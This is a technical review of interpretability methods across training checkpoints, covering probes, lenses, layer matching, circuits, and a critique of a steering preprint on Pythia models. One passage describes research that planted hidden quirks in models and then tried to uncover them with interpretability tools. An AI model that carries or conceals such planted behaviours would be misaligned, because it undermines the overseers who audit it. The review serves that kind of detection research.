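A researcher who probes several checkpoints can train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them (a frozen instrument), or train a new probe for each checkpoint (a refitted instrument).

Suppose the activations for singular and plural subjects lie on average 1.5 units to either side of a boundary, with a random variation of one unit in every direction. A probe trained at an early checkpoint then scores 93%. The table compares its score at a later checkpoint with the score of a probe trained at that later checkpoint.

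| Change between the checkpoints | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| Same signal, direction turned by 53° | 82% | 93% |
| Same direction, signal weakened to 0.9 units | 82% | 82% |
| Signal replaced by a different one at right angles | 50% | 93% |

A frozen probe's score can't show whether the direction has rotated or the signal has weakened. Refitting the probe on the later activations distinguishes these cases but doesn't detect a change in what the probe measures. For example, the early activations might encode whether a noun ends in "s", and the later ones whether it is plural. Both features predict grammatical number well on ordinary sentences, so the refitted probe's score could stay at 93% despite the change. Testing both probes on words such as "bus" and "children" would reveal it, because only the refitted probe would classify them correctly.

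If a frozen probe still works at a later checkpoint, that is good evidence that the same direction carries the same information, because the probe was not refitted. If it fails, the information may have moved, weakened or disappeared. If a refitted probe works, the information is linearly available at that checkpoint, but its direction may have changed.

Running both tests takes little compute. A researcher who trains a probe at each of eight checkpoints can test every probe at every checkpoint, which gives 64 scores from eight trained probes. The eight scores from testing each probe at its own checkpoint form the refitted curve, and the other 56 show how well each probe works at other checkpoints. If a probe from step 4,000 works at step 8,000 but not at step 1,000, the direction probably stabilized between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

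Researchers face the same choice when they intervene on a model. They can ablate the same head at every checkpoint, or search each checkpoint for the head that performs the function there.

Researchers usually can't reuse a trained probe unchanged on a model of a different size, because the activations differ in width. They can only keep the procedure the same: the sentences, the number of training examples, and the rules for choosing the layer and the probe's settings. Fine-tuned copies of one model have activations of the same width, so a probe trained on one copy can work on another.

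Nobody seems to have compared frozen and refitted probes systematically over a language model's pretraining. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Read Out*, a 2026 preprint about the last step of the model's computation.

### Changes in the model's output map

That last step multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix called the unembedding, or output map. The matrix has one row of numbers, $w_v$, for each token $v$, and the token's logit is $h\cdot w_v$. The margin between "are" and "is" is therefore

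$$m=h\cdot d,\qquad d=w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$$

Training changes both $h$ and $d$, so the margin changes between two checkpoints by

$$\Delta m=\Delta h\cdot d+h\cdot\Delta d+\Delta h\cdot\Delta d$$

For example, let $h=(2,1)$ and $d=(-1,1)$ at the first checkpoint, which gives a margin of −1 and the answer "is". If only the output map changes, to $d=(1,0)$, the margin is 2 and the answer is "are". If the hidden state also changes, to $(3,1)$, the margin is 3. Comparing the first and last margins gives only the total rise of 4, which consists of −1 from changing the hidden state alone, 3 from changing the output map alone and 2 from the two changing together.

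*Learning to Read Out* found that the choice of output map can change which word a hidden state favours in Pythia-1B. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at step 1,000 favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's output map, but "are" when decoded with the final checkpoint's.

The output map changes most early in training. The researchers described its rows at 32 checkpoints with one shared set of directions, and measured how fast these directions grew, shrank and turned. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the changes were concentrated between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training). In OLMo-2-7B, they peaked at 1% to 3% of training, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance ($p=0.12$). Many reported transitions, including the formation of induction heads, fall in or near this early period.

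When a capability seems to appear during training can therefore depend on how it is measured. In Pythia-6.9B, a refitted probe for whether a subject was singular or plural was close to its ceiling by step 512, when the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Replacing the output map with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve the model's choice. The hidden state already separated singular from plural, but along a direction that none of these maps used to choose the verb. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the refitted probe had not simply learned the task from the words.

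**Swapping output maps.** Applying one checkpoint's output map to another checkpoint's hidden states is a frozen measurement, with the same weakness as a frozen probe. On Wikipedia text, applying the step 1,000 map to Pythia-1B's step 256 states lowered prediction loss by 1.50 nats. A later map still did better than the earlier one after the researchers rotated it to match the earlier one as closely as possible, so on ordinary text the output map did lag behind the hidden states.

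The result for grammar was less robust. The final map raised accuracy on the step 1,000 states from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% after a similar rotation. Whether the final map seems better or worse than the model's own depends on how the researcher aligns the two checkpoints' coordinates, so a gain from swapping maps is worth testing both with and without alignment.

The researchers also trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output map learned. Each fourfold increase in the map's learning rate halved the step at which its typical direction peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed closed by step 1,024 in the two faster models and by step 2,048 in the slowest. The models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, so a setting that hardly affects final loss can change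 when a model seems to learn something. Each setting had only one run, and the output map holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

### Lenses

The **logit lens**, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output map to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, such as layer 10, as if it were the last layer's. It then lists the tokens with the highest logits. If "Paris" first tops the list at layer 15, a researcher may conclude that the model's answer is fixed at that layer.

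The lens uses each checkpoint's own output map, so it changes along with the model. For example, "Paris" might be the top prediction from layer 15 onward at step 4,000 but at no layer at step 500. This could be because the intermediate layers have learned the fact or because the output map has learned to express it. Using the last checkpoint's map throughout keeps the lens constant, but that map may fit the hidden states of early checkpoints badly.

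The lens also assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the **tuned lens** to relax this assumption. It learns a linear transformation and an offset for each layer, trained to match the model's final-layer prediction. This corrects for differences between layers but not for an output map that lags behind the model's internal representations. At an early checkpoint, the target is the model's immature output, so training doesn't push the tuned lens to reveal information that this output doesn't yet express.

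The newer Jacobian lens also corrects for changes between layers. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted one on a base model and used it to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned copies. A low score from a frozen lens could mean either that the behaviour is hard to see in the activations or that the lens no longer fits the copy. Refitting the lens on a few copies would help show which.

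For early checkpoints, *Learning to Read Out* recommends reporting the model's own answers alongside a probe's score on the same task, the probe's score at step 0, and the results with output maps from other checkpoints. The gap between the model's answers and the probe's results is mainly a problem early in training. Later, each hidden state works best with the output map from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one.

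### Matching depth

Comparing models also requires choosing a layer. Reblitz-Richardson compared how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct respond when a patch adds harmful content to a request or removes it. The comparison used an asymmetry score, which is positive if adding the content has the larger effect on refusal and negative if removing it does.

| Layer patched | Llama | OLMo | Difference |
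|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 (95% interval 0.16 to 1.61) |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 (no interval given) |

Patching to remove harmful content lowered Llama's refusal measure by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14, but by only 0.014 at layer 16. Llama's answer was apparently determined by layer 16, so the patch came too late. This explains the layer 16 results more simply than the idea that Llama can be pushed into refusing but not out of it. In OLMo, the same patch at layer 16 still lowered refusal by 0.62.

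The shrinking difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.26 lies inside the interval for the layer 16 result. If the two models' errors at layer 12 are independent, their separate intervals imply a difference between about −0.1 and 0.6, so a moderate asymmetry is still possible. A fuller run at layer 12 also measured the effect of removing harmful content from Llama as 0.57 instead of 0.11, so the direction of that effect is better established than its size. The layer-by-layer results are better evidence that the timing of the decision explains the apparent difference.

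Researchers can match layers in several ways, including by layer number and by relative depth. Matching by number fails when models have different depths, since the sixth layer is the last in Pythia-70M but an early one in Pythia-12B, which has 36. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 18 of Pythia-12B. It would not have prevented the error with Llama and OLMo, because both have 32 layers and layer 16 is halfway through each.

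Matching layers by relative depth can fail even between models of the same architecture and size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest such heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the random seed differed. Across sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but their positions varied a lot.

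The third option is to match by a **functional event**, such as the last layer at which a patch can still change the decision. This option comes closest to suiting the comparison of Llama and OLMo, but it requires first measuring the event with an instrument that has its own validity range. The event may also not exist at an early checkpoint, where the model has no stable answer. Reblitz-Richardson's choice of layer 12 was a compromise, since that layer comes before the decision in both models but by different distances.

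When there is enough compute, it is better to measure every layer and report the whole curve with the event marked. Readers can then see whether two models differ in the size of an effect or only in where it occurs.

### Circuits whose heads change

A circuit can keep working while its components change, so a researcher's account of how it developed depends on whether the instrument is frozen or refitted at each checkpoint. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect object task and choosing a verb to match its subject. At each checkpoint, they ranked connections with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. This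 instrument was refitted, since the circuit could consist of different heads each time.

Heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task appeared at similar times across model sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000), at about the same time as the models learned the task. Some heads later lost their function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as numbers and weekdays, lost this function late in training while a head in a different layer took it over. Someone tracking only the original heads would have reported that the mechanisms disappeared, though the model's performance stayed stable.

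Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same by dividing it into steps and measuring how much of each step the expected kinds of heads accounted for. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None changed dramatically during training. The algorithm was similar in larger models, though Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used.

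They measured these shares only at checkpoints where every expected type of head was already present, so the results show that the algorithm lasts once it has formed, but not whether the model solved the task differently before that.

Circuits also had more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. But larger models have more components in total (1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, compared with 48 in Pythia-70M), so the number of heads in a circuit could rise even if the share of heads fell. Reporting both the number and the share would make the comparison clearer.

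### Components whose surroundings change

A head can become more or less important even if its own weights stay the same, because the components before and after it change. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how large this influence can be. Their preprint covers all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets.

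They compared two measurements of each component. One was the effect of ablating it. The other came from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If they moved a component's weights by a small random amount of size $r$, the model's output distribution changed on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]\approx A\,r^2$$

A large $A$ means the model's predictions are sensitive to the component's exact weights. The unit of $r$ was the typical weight size at the final checkpoint, so a given $r$ meant the same change at every checkpoint. If $A$ reliably tracked ablation effects, researchers could use it to watch for new mechanisms during training without designing an ablation for each one.

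After adjusting for the model's loss, weight scale and training step, changes in $A$ between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the ablation effect. But this mostly reflected a trend shared across the whole model, since pairing each component's $A$ with the median ablation effect of all components gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50. So $A$ is a better indicator of when components in general become important than of which ones do.

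Ji and colleagues then built hybrid models from the weights of neighbouring checkpoints to find out why $A$ changed. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier parts of the model for 35% and later parts for 44%. The researchers did not divide up the ablation effects this way, but those also depend on the rest of the model, so a head's growing effect does not prove that the head itself has learned anything.

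A different measure, specific to each component, tracked the ablation effect much more closely. It records how much the output changes when a component's activation grows or shrinks slightly. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. However, shrinking an activation slightly is itself a mild ablation, so the two measures were likely to agree.

Ji and colleagues' refitted probes also show the value of a step 0 baseline. The $R^2$ of a probe for bracket nesting depth was already 0.86 before training, while that of a probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training.

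### When the test items change with the checkpoint

Researchers often restrict a measurement to items the model answers correctly, or to those it still gets wrong. The set of items then changes during training, so the curve can move even if the measured value for each item stays the same.

Suppose a probe reads a variable with 90% accuracy on easy items and 60% on hard ones at every checkpoint, and the researcher probes only the items that the model answers correctly. At an early checkpoint, 80% of those items are easy, so the probe's average accuracy is 84%. At a later checkpoint, the model answers every item correctly and half of the items are easy, so the average falls to 75%. The model's improvement lowers the average by adding hard items to the probed set, although the probe is as accurate as before on each kind of item.

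*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) has the opposite selection problem. This single-author preprint studies a 30-million-parameter model that answers questions by following chains of relations between invented entities. A probe could predict some of the model's future answers slightly better than chance. Lam-Muir then examined whether this early information grew during training, but counted an item only while the model still got it wrong, so items dropped out of the test as the model improved.

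Before recording any activations for the curve, Lam-Muir checked whether a fixed set of items could replace the changing one. The plan required at least two items for each of 40 possible answers. No set met this requirement across even two consecutive checkpoints, and no item remained eligible at every checkpoint. Lam-Muir therefore declared the curve impossible to evaluate, which leaves open whether the information grew, and refused to smooth the curve or relax the requirement to get a result.

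From one step to the next, 54.6% of eligible items stayed eligible, and 8.9% left because the model had learned them. If both figures are percentages of the same starting set, most of the items that left did so for other reasons. Learning would still bias the curve, because the items the model learns are not a random sample.

The simplest remedy is to probe the same items at every checkpoint, whether or not the model answers them correctly. Choosing only the items that the final checkpoint gets right would introduce another bias, because accuracy on them must be 100% at that checkpoint. If a measurement needs a restricted set, the researcher can group the items by difficulty and give each group the same weight at every checkpoint. In the example, equal weights give 75% at both checkpoints, which correctly shows no change. This works only if every group has enough items at each checkpoint,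 and in Lam-Muir's data the groups ran out of items.

The number of checkpoints can also affect how a curve looks. In the same preprint, accuracy on a harder version of the task was zero at 71% of 1,643 checkpoints, including the last, and never exceeded 3 correct answers out of 40. An automatic rule based mainly on the highest value labelled this a gradual climb. The highest of a set of noisy values tends to rise as the set grows, so a model with more saved checkpoints can seem to reach a threshold earlier. Comparing models at the same steps and requiring several consecutive checkpoints above the threshold make this error less likely.

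### Generalizing to models and checkpoints nobody tested

Before claiming that a finding holds in other models, a researcher has to say which part of it should carry over. Trott distinguishes what a component does, when it develops in training, where it sits in the model, which other components it works with, and what its weights or activations look like geometrically. A finding may generalize in one of these respects but not in another.

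The attention heads Trott studied were much more consistent across models in timing than in position. Attention to the previous token rose at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes, and a single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of the higher peak may be a selection effect, because Trott used the strongest head in each model and larger models have more heads to choose from. The study measured where the heads attend but did not test whether the models rely on them.

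Trends seen in smaller models don't always continue in larger ones. Tigges and colleagues could include Pythia-6.9B and 12B when they measured performance alone. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect object task fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same rate as Pythia-160M. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong learning curve for the largest ones.

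Even when models behave similarly, an interpretability method may work better on some than on others. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models of about one billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points. They then tried to reveal the quirks with four interpretability methods, including steering and the logit lens. In most cases, the gap between the easiest and hardest models to interpret was large. Which training method made a quirk easiest to find also varied with the quirk, the interpretability method and the base model. An interpretability method that succeeds on a model with a planted behaviour may therefore fail on one that acquired the same behaviour in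 another way.

A change of text can matter as much as a change of model, so results on different texts belong in different cells even when the model and checkpoint are the same. At Pythia-1B's final checkpoint, the component rankings from one of Ji and colleagues' geometric measures and from ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

The most direct way to support generalizing is to test a prediction. A researcher who has validated an instrument at 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters can predict its result at one billion, measure it there, and then do the same at 6.9 billion. Success at one billion supports filling gaps between tested sizes, and success at 6.9 billion gives some support for going beyond them. The researcher must fix the layer rule, test items and pass marks before looking at the new cell, because small adjustments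 afterward can make almost any prediction succeed.

Having many checkpoints doesn't make up for having few training runs. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history, so Ji and colleagues resampled theirs in blocks of 16 when calculating uncertainty. This turns 154 checkpoints into about ten blocks, all from a single run. Pythia has additional random seeds only for models up to 410 million parameters, and each larger size has one run on the standard data and one on the deduplicated data. A difference between Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B could therefore be due to size or to chance differences between runs, and the public checkpoints can't fully separate the two.

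## A worked validity map over six model sizes and eight checkpoints

*Lagged Coupling*, Xun's single-author preprint of September 2026, is a good study for trying out the checks from the earlier sections because it covers a regular grid of model sizes and checkpoints and reports its own noise floors. Xun's main claim is that a probe can read a variable from a model's activations long before steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answers. Calculations marked "own calculation" are this report's, based on Xun's published figures.

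### Design and measures

Xun used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The first seven checkpoints double from step 1,000 to step 64,000, and the eighth is the end of training at step 143,000. All the weights had passed Xun's hash check. Xun tested each model at each checkpoint on four families of tasks with a fixed answer format, which makes 192 units. The main results pool the tasks, so in this section a cell is one of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint.

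Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a new logistic probe on development data, chose where in the model to read and steer, and then froze both choices for the test data.

The first measure, internal readability, is the probe's AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ are random prompts with the two values of the variable. Behavioural readability uses the same formula but replaces $s$ with the model's answer score, computed from its output. Both measures are 0.5 at chance.

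The third measure, causal efficacy, comes from steering. Xun added a multiple of the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream and measured the average change in the answer score $a$. In outline:

$$h'=h+\lambda w,\qquad e(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[a(h')-a(h)],\qquad z_e=\frac{\bar e}{s_e}$$

where $\bar e$ is the effect measured on paired runs and $s_e$ is its estimated spread. A positive value means that pushing towards the right answer helped. Random directions of the same length at the same place in the model supply the null, and Xun counts a cell as significant if $z_e$ is at least 2 or at most −2.

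### The preregistered verdict

Xun registered two hypotheses about when steering starts to work. The first was that this onset shifts with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87, so the onset could move in either direction or not at all. The second was that control strengthens over training. A majority vote was to decide this, but it tied three to three. Under Xun's rules, both results were therefore "indeterminate".

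The claim that variables become readable before they become causal comes from a separate analysis of the order in which the three measures rise. In the most common pattern, found in 11 units, internal readability rose first and the other measures followed. No unit showed the reverse order.

However, the reverse order could hardly have appeared in this grid, because the probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint, step 1,000. At best, steering could have tied with them by also working at that step.

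Xun also claims that the lag does not shrink in larger models. The slope for how far the other measures catch up has an interval from −0.722 to 0.438, which is compatible with a lag that shrinks or grows as well as one that stays the same.

One preregistered test had a positive result. Xun found that a model's prior bias towards particular answers grows with size, but the interval for the slope runs from 0.00062 to 0.291, which barely excludes zero. The 24 data points come from only six models, so the interval is probably too narrow unless the regression allowed for similarity between results from the same model.

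### Probes at their ceiling

The lowest probe score on development data in the study was 0.990, so these scores don't show when the variable first became readable. It may have become readable at any point in the first 1,000 steps, or a probe may have been able to read it from the untrained network.

Pythia's public checkpoints would narrow this down. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that the suite includes the model at initialization and ten further checkpoints up to step 512. Xun's grid includes none of these. Xun's summary lists random directions as a control for steering, but no text-only or untrained baseline for the probe. Either baseline could be high, as the untrained one was for bracket depth in Ji and colleagues' study.

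The scores are less uniform on test data. Xun flagged 3 of the 192 units, all from the largest model, because their test and development scores differed by more than 0.10, though by less than 0.12. A development score of at least 0.990 can't rise by that much, so their test scores must have been lower, between about 0.87 and 0.90 (own calculation). Those scores are still far above chance, but "saturated everywhere" describes only the development data.

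Saturation also affects the steering results. Xun steered each unit at its best site, and if the choice of site relied on probe scores, it was a choice among near-ties. In Jiang's small Mamba model, two layers with equal probe scores responded very differently to ablation, so some of Xun's null results could come from steering at the wrong layer.

### The model's own answers

Xun published complete series of behavioural readability for the four largest models, measured on development data:

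| Step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

This measure does not saturate in any cell, so it can show development where the probe can't. Ten of the 32 scores lie within 0.05 of chance, all at step 8,000 or earlier. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether a score of 0.53 reflects a weak ability or none.

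Xun concludes that behavioural readability develops later in larger models, but the table doesn't show this. The 1B model never reaches 0.75. The next three sizes first pass it at steps 32,000, 16,000 and 32,000.

When a model scores near chance, a null steering result may only show that it hasn't learned the task. If the model doesn't yet use the variable to choose its answer, steering the variable along any direction should have little effect through the model's normal computation. The later checkpoints are better tests of whether the probe's direction matters, because the larger models answer well above chance by then.

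### Five significant cells out of 48

The table gives $z_e$ for every cell, with significant values in bold.

| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | **2.49** |
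| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

Noise alone would put 4.6% of z-scores beyond 2 in either direction, or about 2 of 48. If the cells were independent, five or more such scores would occur by chance about 7% of the time (own calculation). The total is therefore weak evidence that steering had any effect.

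The positions of the significant cells are more informative. Four of the five are negative and fall at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xun argues that chance would rarely produce such a cluster, and the rest of the table supports this. All 12 values at those two steps are negative, and they average −1.39. The average of 12 independent noise values has a standard error of 0.29, so −1.39 is nearly five standard errors below zero. The 36 later values average 0.27 with a standard error of 0.17, which is compatible with zero (own calculations).

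The calculation overstates the evidence somewhat. The six models saw the same training data in the same order, and Xun tested them on the same families of tasks, so the errors may be correlated. Choosing the first two checkpoints after seeing the results also favours the finding. Even so, the early negative effect is the clearest signal in the grid.

Two other studies make an early reversal plausible. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through a period of preferring the wrong name on the indirect object task. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Replacing the activations at the repeated name's second mention raised the correct name's margin by 0.95 logits at that checkpoint, but lowered it by 4.1 at the end of training. Random replacements had almost the same effects, so the sign depended on disrupting that position, not on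 inserting another name. The same part of a prompt can thus harm an answer early in training and support it later. This explanation may not apply to Xun's models, which were near chance, not clearly below it, at the early significant cells with published scores.

The second study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), steered checkpoints of another model family, Crystal. Steering towards correct reasoning answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. The team used a scaling factor of 40 in each of ten layers at every checkpoint, so some of the early drop in accuracy may have come from steering too strongly.

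The only significant positive cell is the 12B model at step 8,000, with a value of 2.49. Among 36 later cells, at least one value that far from zero would occur by chance about 37% of the time (own calculation). Xun treats the result cautiously and makes no claim about timing. The development data gave a similar value, 2.04, so noise from the choice of prompts is a less likely explanation. But both results used the same probe direction, which may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the variable.

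### Steering effects and the noise floor

The last column gives a rough detection threshold (own calculation), which is three times Xun's noise floor, the median effect of random pushes. This assumes the noise is normally distributed and centred on zero.

| Model | Noise floor | Three times the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.00398 | 0.012 |
| 410M | 0.00597 | 0.018 |
| 1B | 0.00619 | 0.019 |
| 2.8B | 0.01179 | 0.035 |
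| 6.9B | 0.0286 | 0.086 |
| 12B | 0.0328 | 0.098 |

No unit push had an effect above 0.016 in any cell. Xun writes that this figure is at or below the floor of the three largest models. That is true of the 6.9B and 12B models, but 0.016 is about 1.4 times the floor of the 2.8B model, which is less noisy than Xun's statement implies. Correcting this doesn't turn any null result into a positive one, because 0.016 is still less than half of 0.035.

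The 12B model at step 8,000 has a more serious problem. A median of 0.0328 implies a standard deviation of about 0.049 for random pushes, so an effect of 0.016 would have a z-score of at most 0.33. The effect would have to be about 0.12 to reach a z-score of 2.49 (own calculations).

Both published figures can be right if they describe different kinds of noise. The floor covers all the 12B checkpoints and tasks, and random pushes may have had much smaller effects at step 8,000. Alternatively, $s_e$ may be the standard error of an average over many prompts, which shrinks as prompts are added, while the floor describes how much the effects of random directions vary. Whatever the reason, $s_e$ in this cell is at most 0.0064, less than a seventh of 0.049.

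To reconcile the figures, a reader needs the raw effect in this cell, the effects of its individual random directions, and the exact definition of $s_e$. If $s_e$ includes only variation between prompts, a z-score of 2.49 suggests that the average effect is not zero, but many random directions could pass the same test. In that case, the early negative cells would also need rechecking.

The other 12B cells suggest the same mismatch. In all eight, the probe direction had at most half the effect of a typical random push. If the effects and the floor came from the same kind of measurement, eight independent cells would all show effects this small by chance about once in 50,000 times (own calculation).

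### The relative size of a unit push

Xun used the same push lengths in every cell, but the activations varied in size. At 12B, the activation along the probe direction, $C$, grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A unit push was therefore about 26 times the size of this activation at step 1,000 and less than half its size at the end (own calculation). The activation grew 47-fold at 2.8B and 38-fold at 6.9B, but only twofold at 160M.

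Xun concludes from this growth that the model encodes the variable more and more strongly in its activations, while its output depends on the variable less and less. The evidence is the effect of a unit push divided by $C$, which is about 0.1% at the end of training for the three largest models. But this ratio falls whenever $C$ grows and the effect stays the same.

At the last 12B checkpoint, the effect is 0.0023 per unit (0.108% of 2.16). If that figure held throughout training and effects grow in proportion to the push, the model's natural activation would contribute 0.0001 to the answer score at step 1,000, when it is 0.038, and 0.005 at the end, when it is 2.16 (own calculation). The variable's contribution would have grown 57-fold while Xun's ratio fell 57-fold. However, 0.0023 is far below the noise floor, so the data don't establish either trend.

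Xun responds to the objection that the push was too weak with two points. The effect stayed flat across all tested strengths in every null cell, and the random directions had the same length as the probe direction. The matched random directions make the comparison within a cell fair, but the flat curves are less convincing because a small slope looks flat when the noise is large. At a slope of 0.0023 per unit, a push of five units would change the score by only 0.012, about a third of the 12B floor (own calculation).

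The noise floors offer better support for Xun. Random unit pushes moved the answer score about eight times as much at 12B as at 160M, so a push of this length is not simply too small to affect the large models. Dose is therefore an unresolved confound and has not been shown to cause the nulls.

Other researchers scale the push to the model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, set it to a multiple of the activations' standard deviation $\sigma$ along the direction:

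$$h'=h+\alpha\sigma w$$

For the same $\alpha$, the push then grows with the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead scale it to the length of the whole activation vector. They then adjust the strength of each direction so that all directions change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The units can make a large difference. In their data, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so one unit is about ten standard deviations of a typical dimension in the Llama model and less than a fiftieth of one in the Gemma model (own calculation).

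A researcher can also keep pushes at a fixed size and report how large they are relative to the activation vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) records how much each push changes the vector's length, for both tested and random directions. In its Qwen model, vectors had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 in the generated text, so the same push was almost twice as large relative to the vectors in the generated text.

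### Whether the probe found the right direction

A null result along one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the variable. The probe may have found a direction that predicts the variable but that later layers don't use.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with regression probes for birth years in Llama-2-7B. They transferred the activation along a probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's and measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's. The error was 13.7 along the direction of an ordinary least-squares probe, the same as without any intervention. It was 7.1 along the direction of a regularized probe and 6.4 along a direction trained specifically to change the output. If they had tried only the least-squares probe, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use birth year along any direction.

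The cause lies in how the probe sets its weights. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with the variable, $\sigma^2$ the variance along the axis, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ here the strength of regularization. Take one axis with a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4, and another with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without regularization their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second axis dominates the probe although the activations hardly vary along it. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01.

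Xun used logistic probes, which this theory doesn't cover. But the risk is easy to check with Jiang's test, which compares the variance along the probe direction with the variance along random directions. The check matters most at early checkpoints, where $C$ was smallest.

A direction that works well for probing may still work poorly for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from the one that best separates two groups of activations to the one that connects their averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. Xun's null results might therefore look different along the difference between averages, which takes almost no extra work to compute.

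Earlier work on Pythia also supports choosing directions by their effects. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared intervention methods on models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the output, did better than the alternatives, including linear probes. The paper then used this method to follow two grammatical phenomena through the training of Pythia-1B and found that the model learned both in discrete stages. Training a direction on its effects can produce one that the model doesn't normally use, so this method needs random controls and new test data too.

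However, probe directions do sometimes affect a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction from one layer changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random sparse-autoencoder features. Removal also doesn't require choosing a dose, because it takes away the whole activation along the direction, however large that activation has become.

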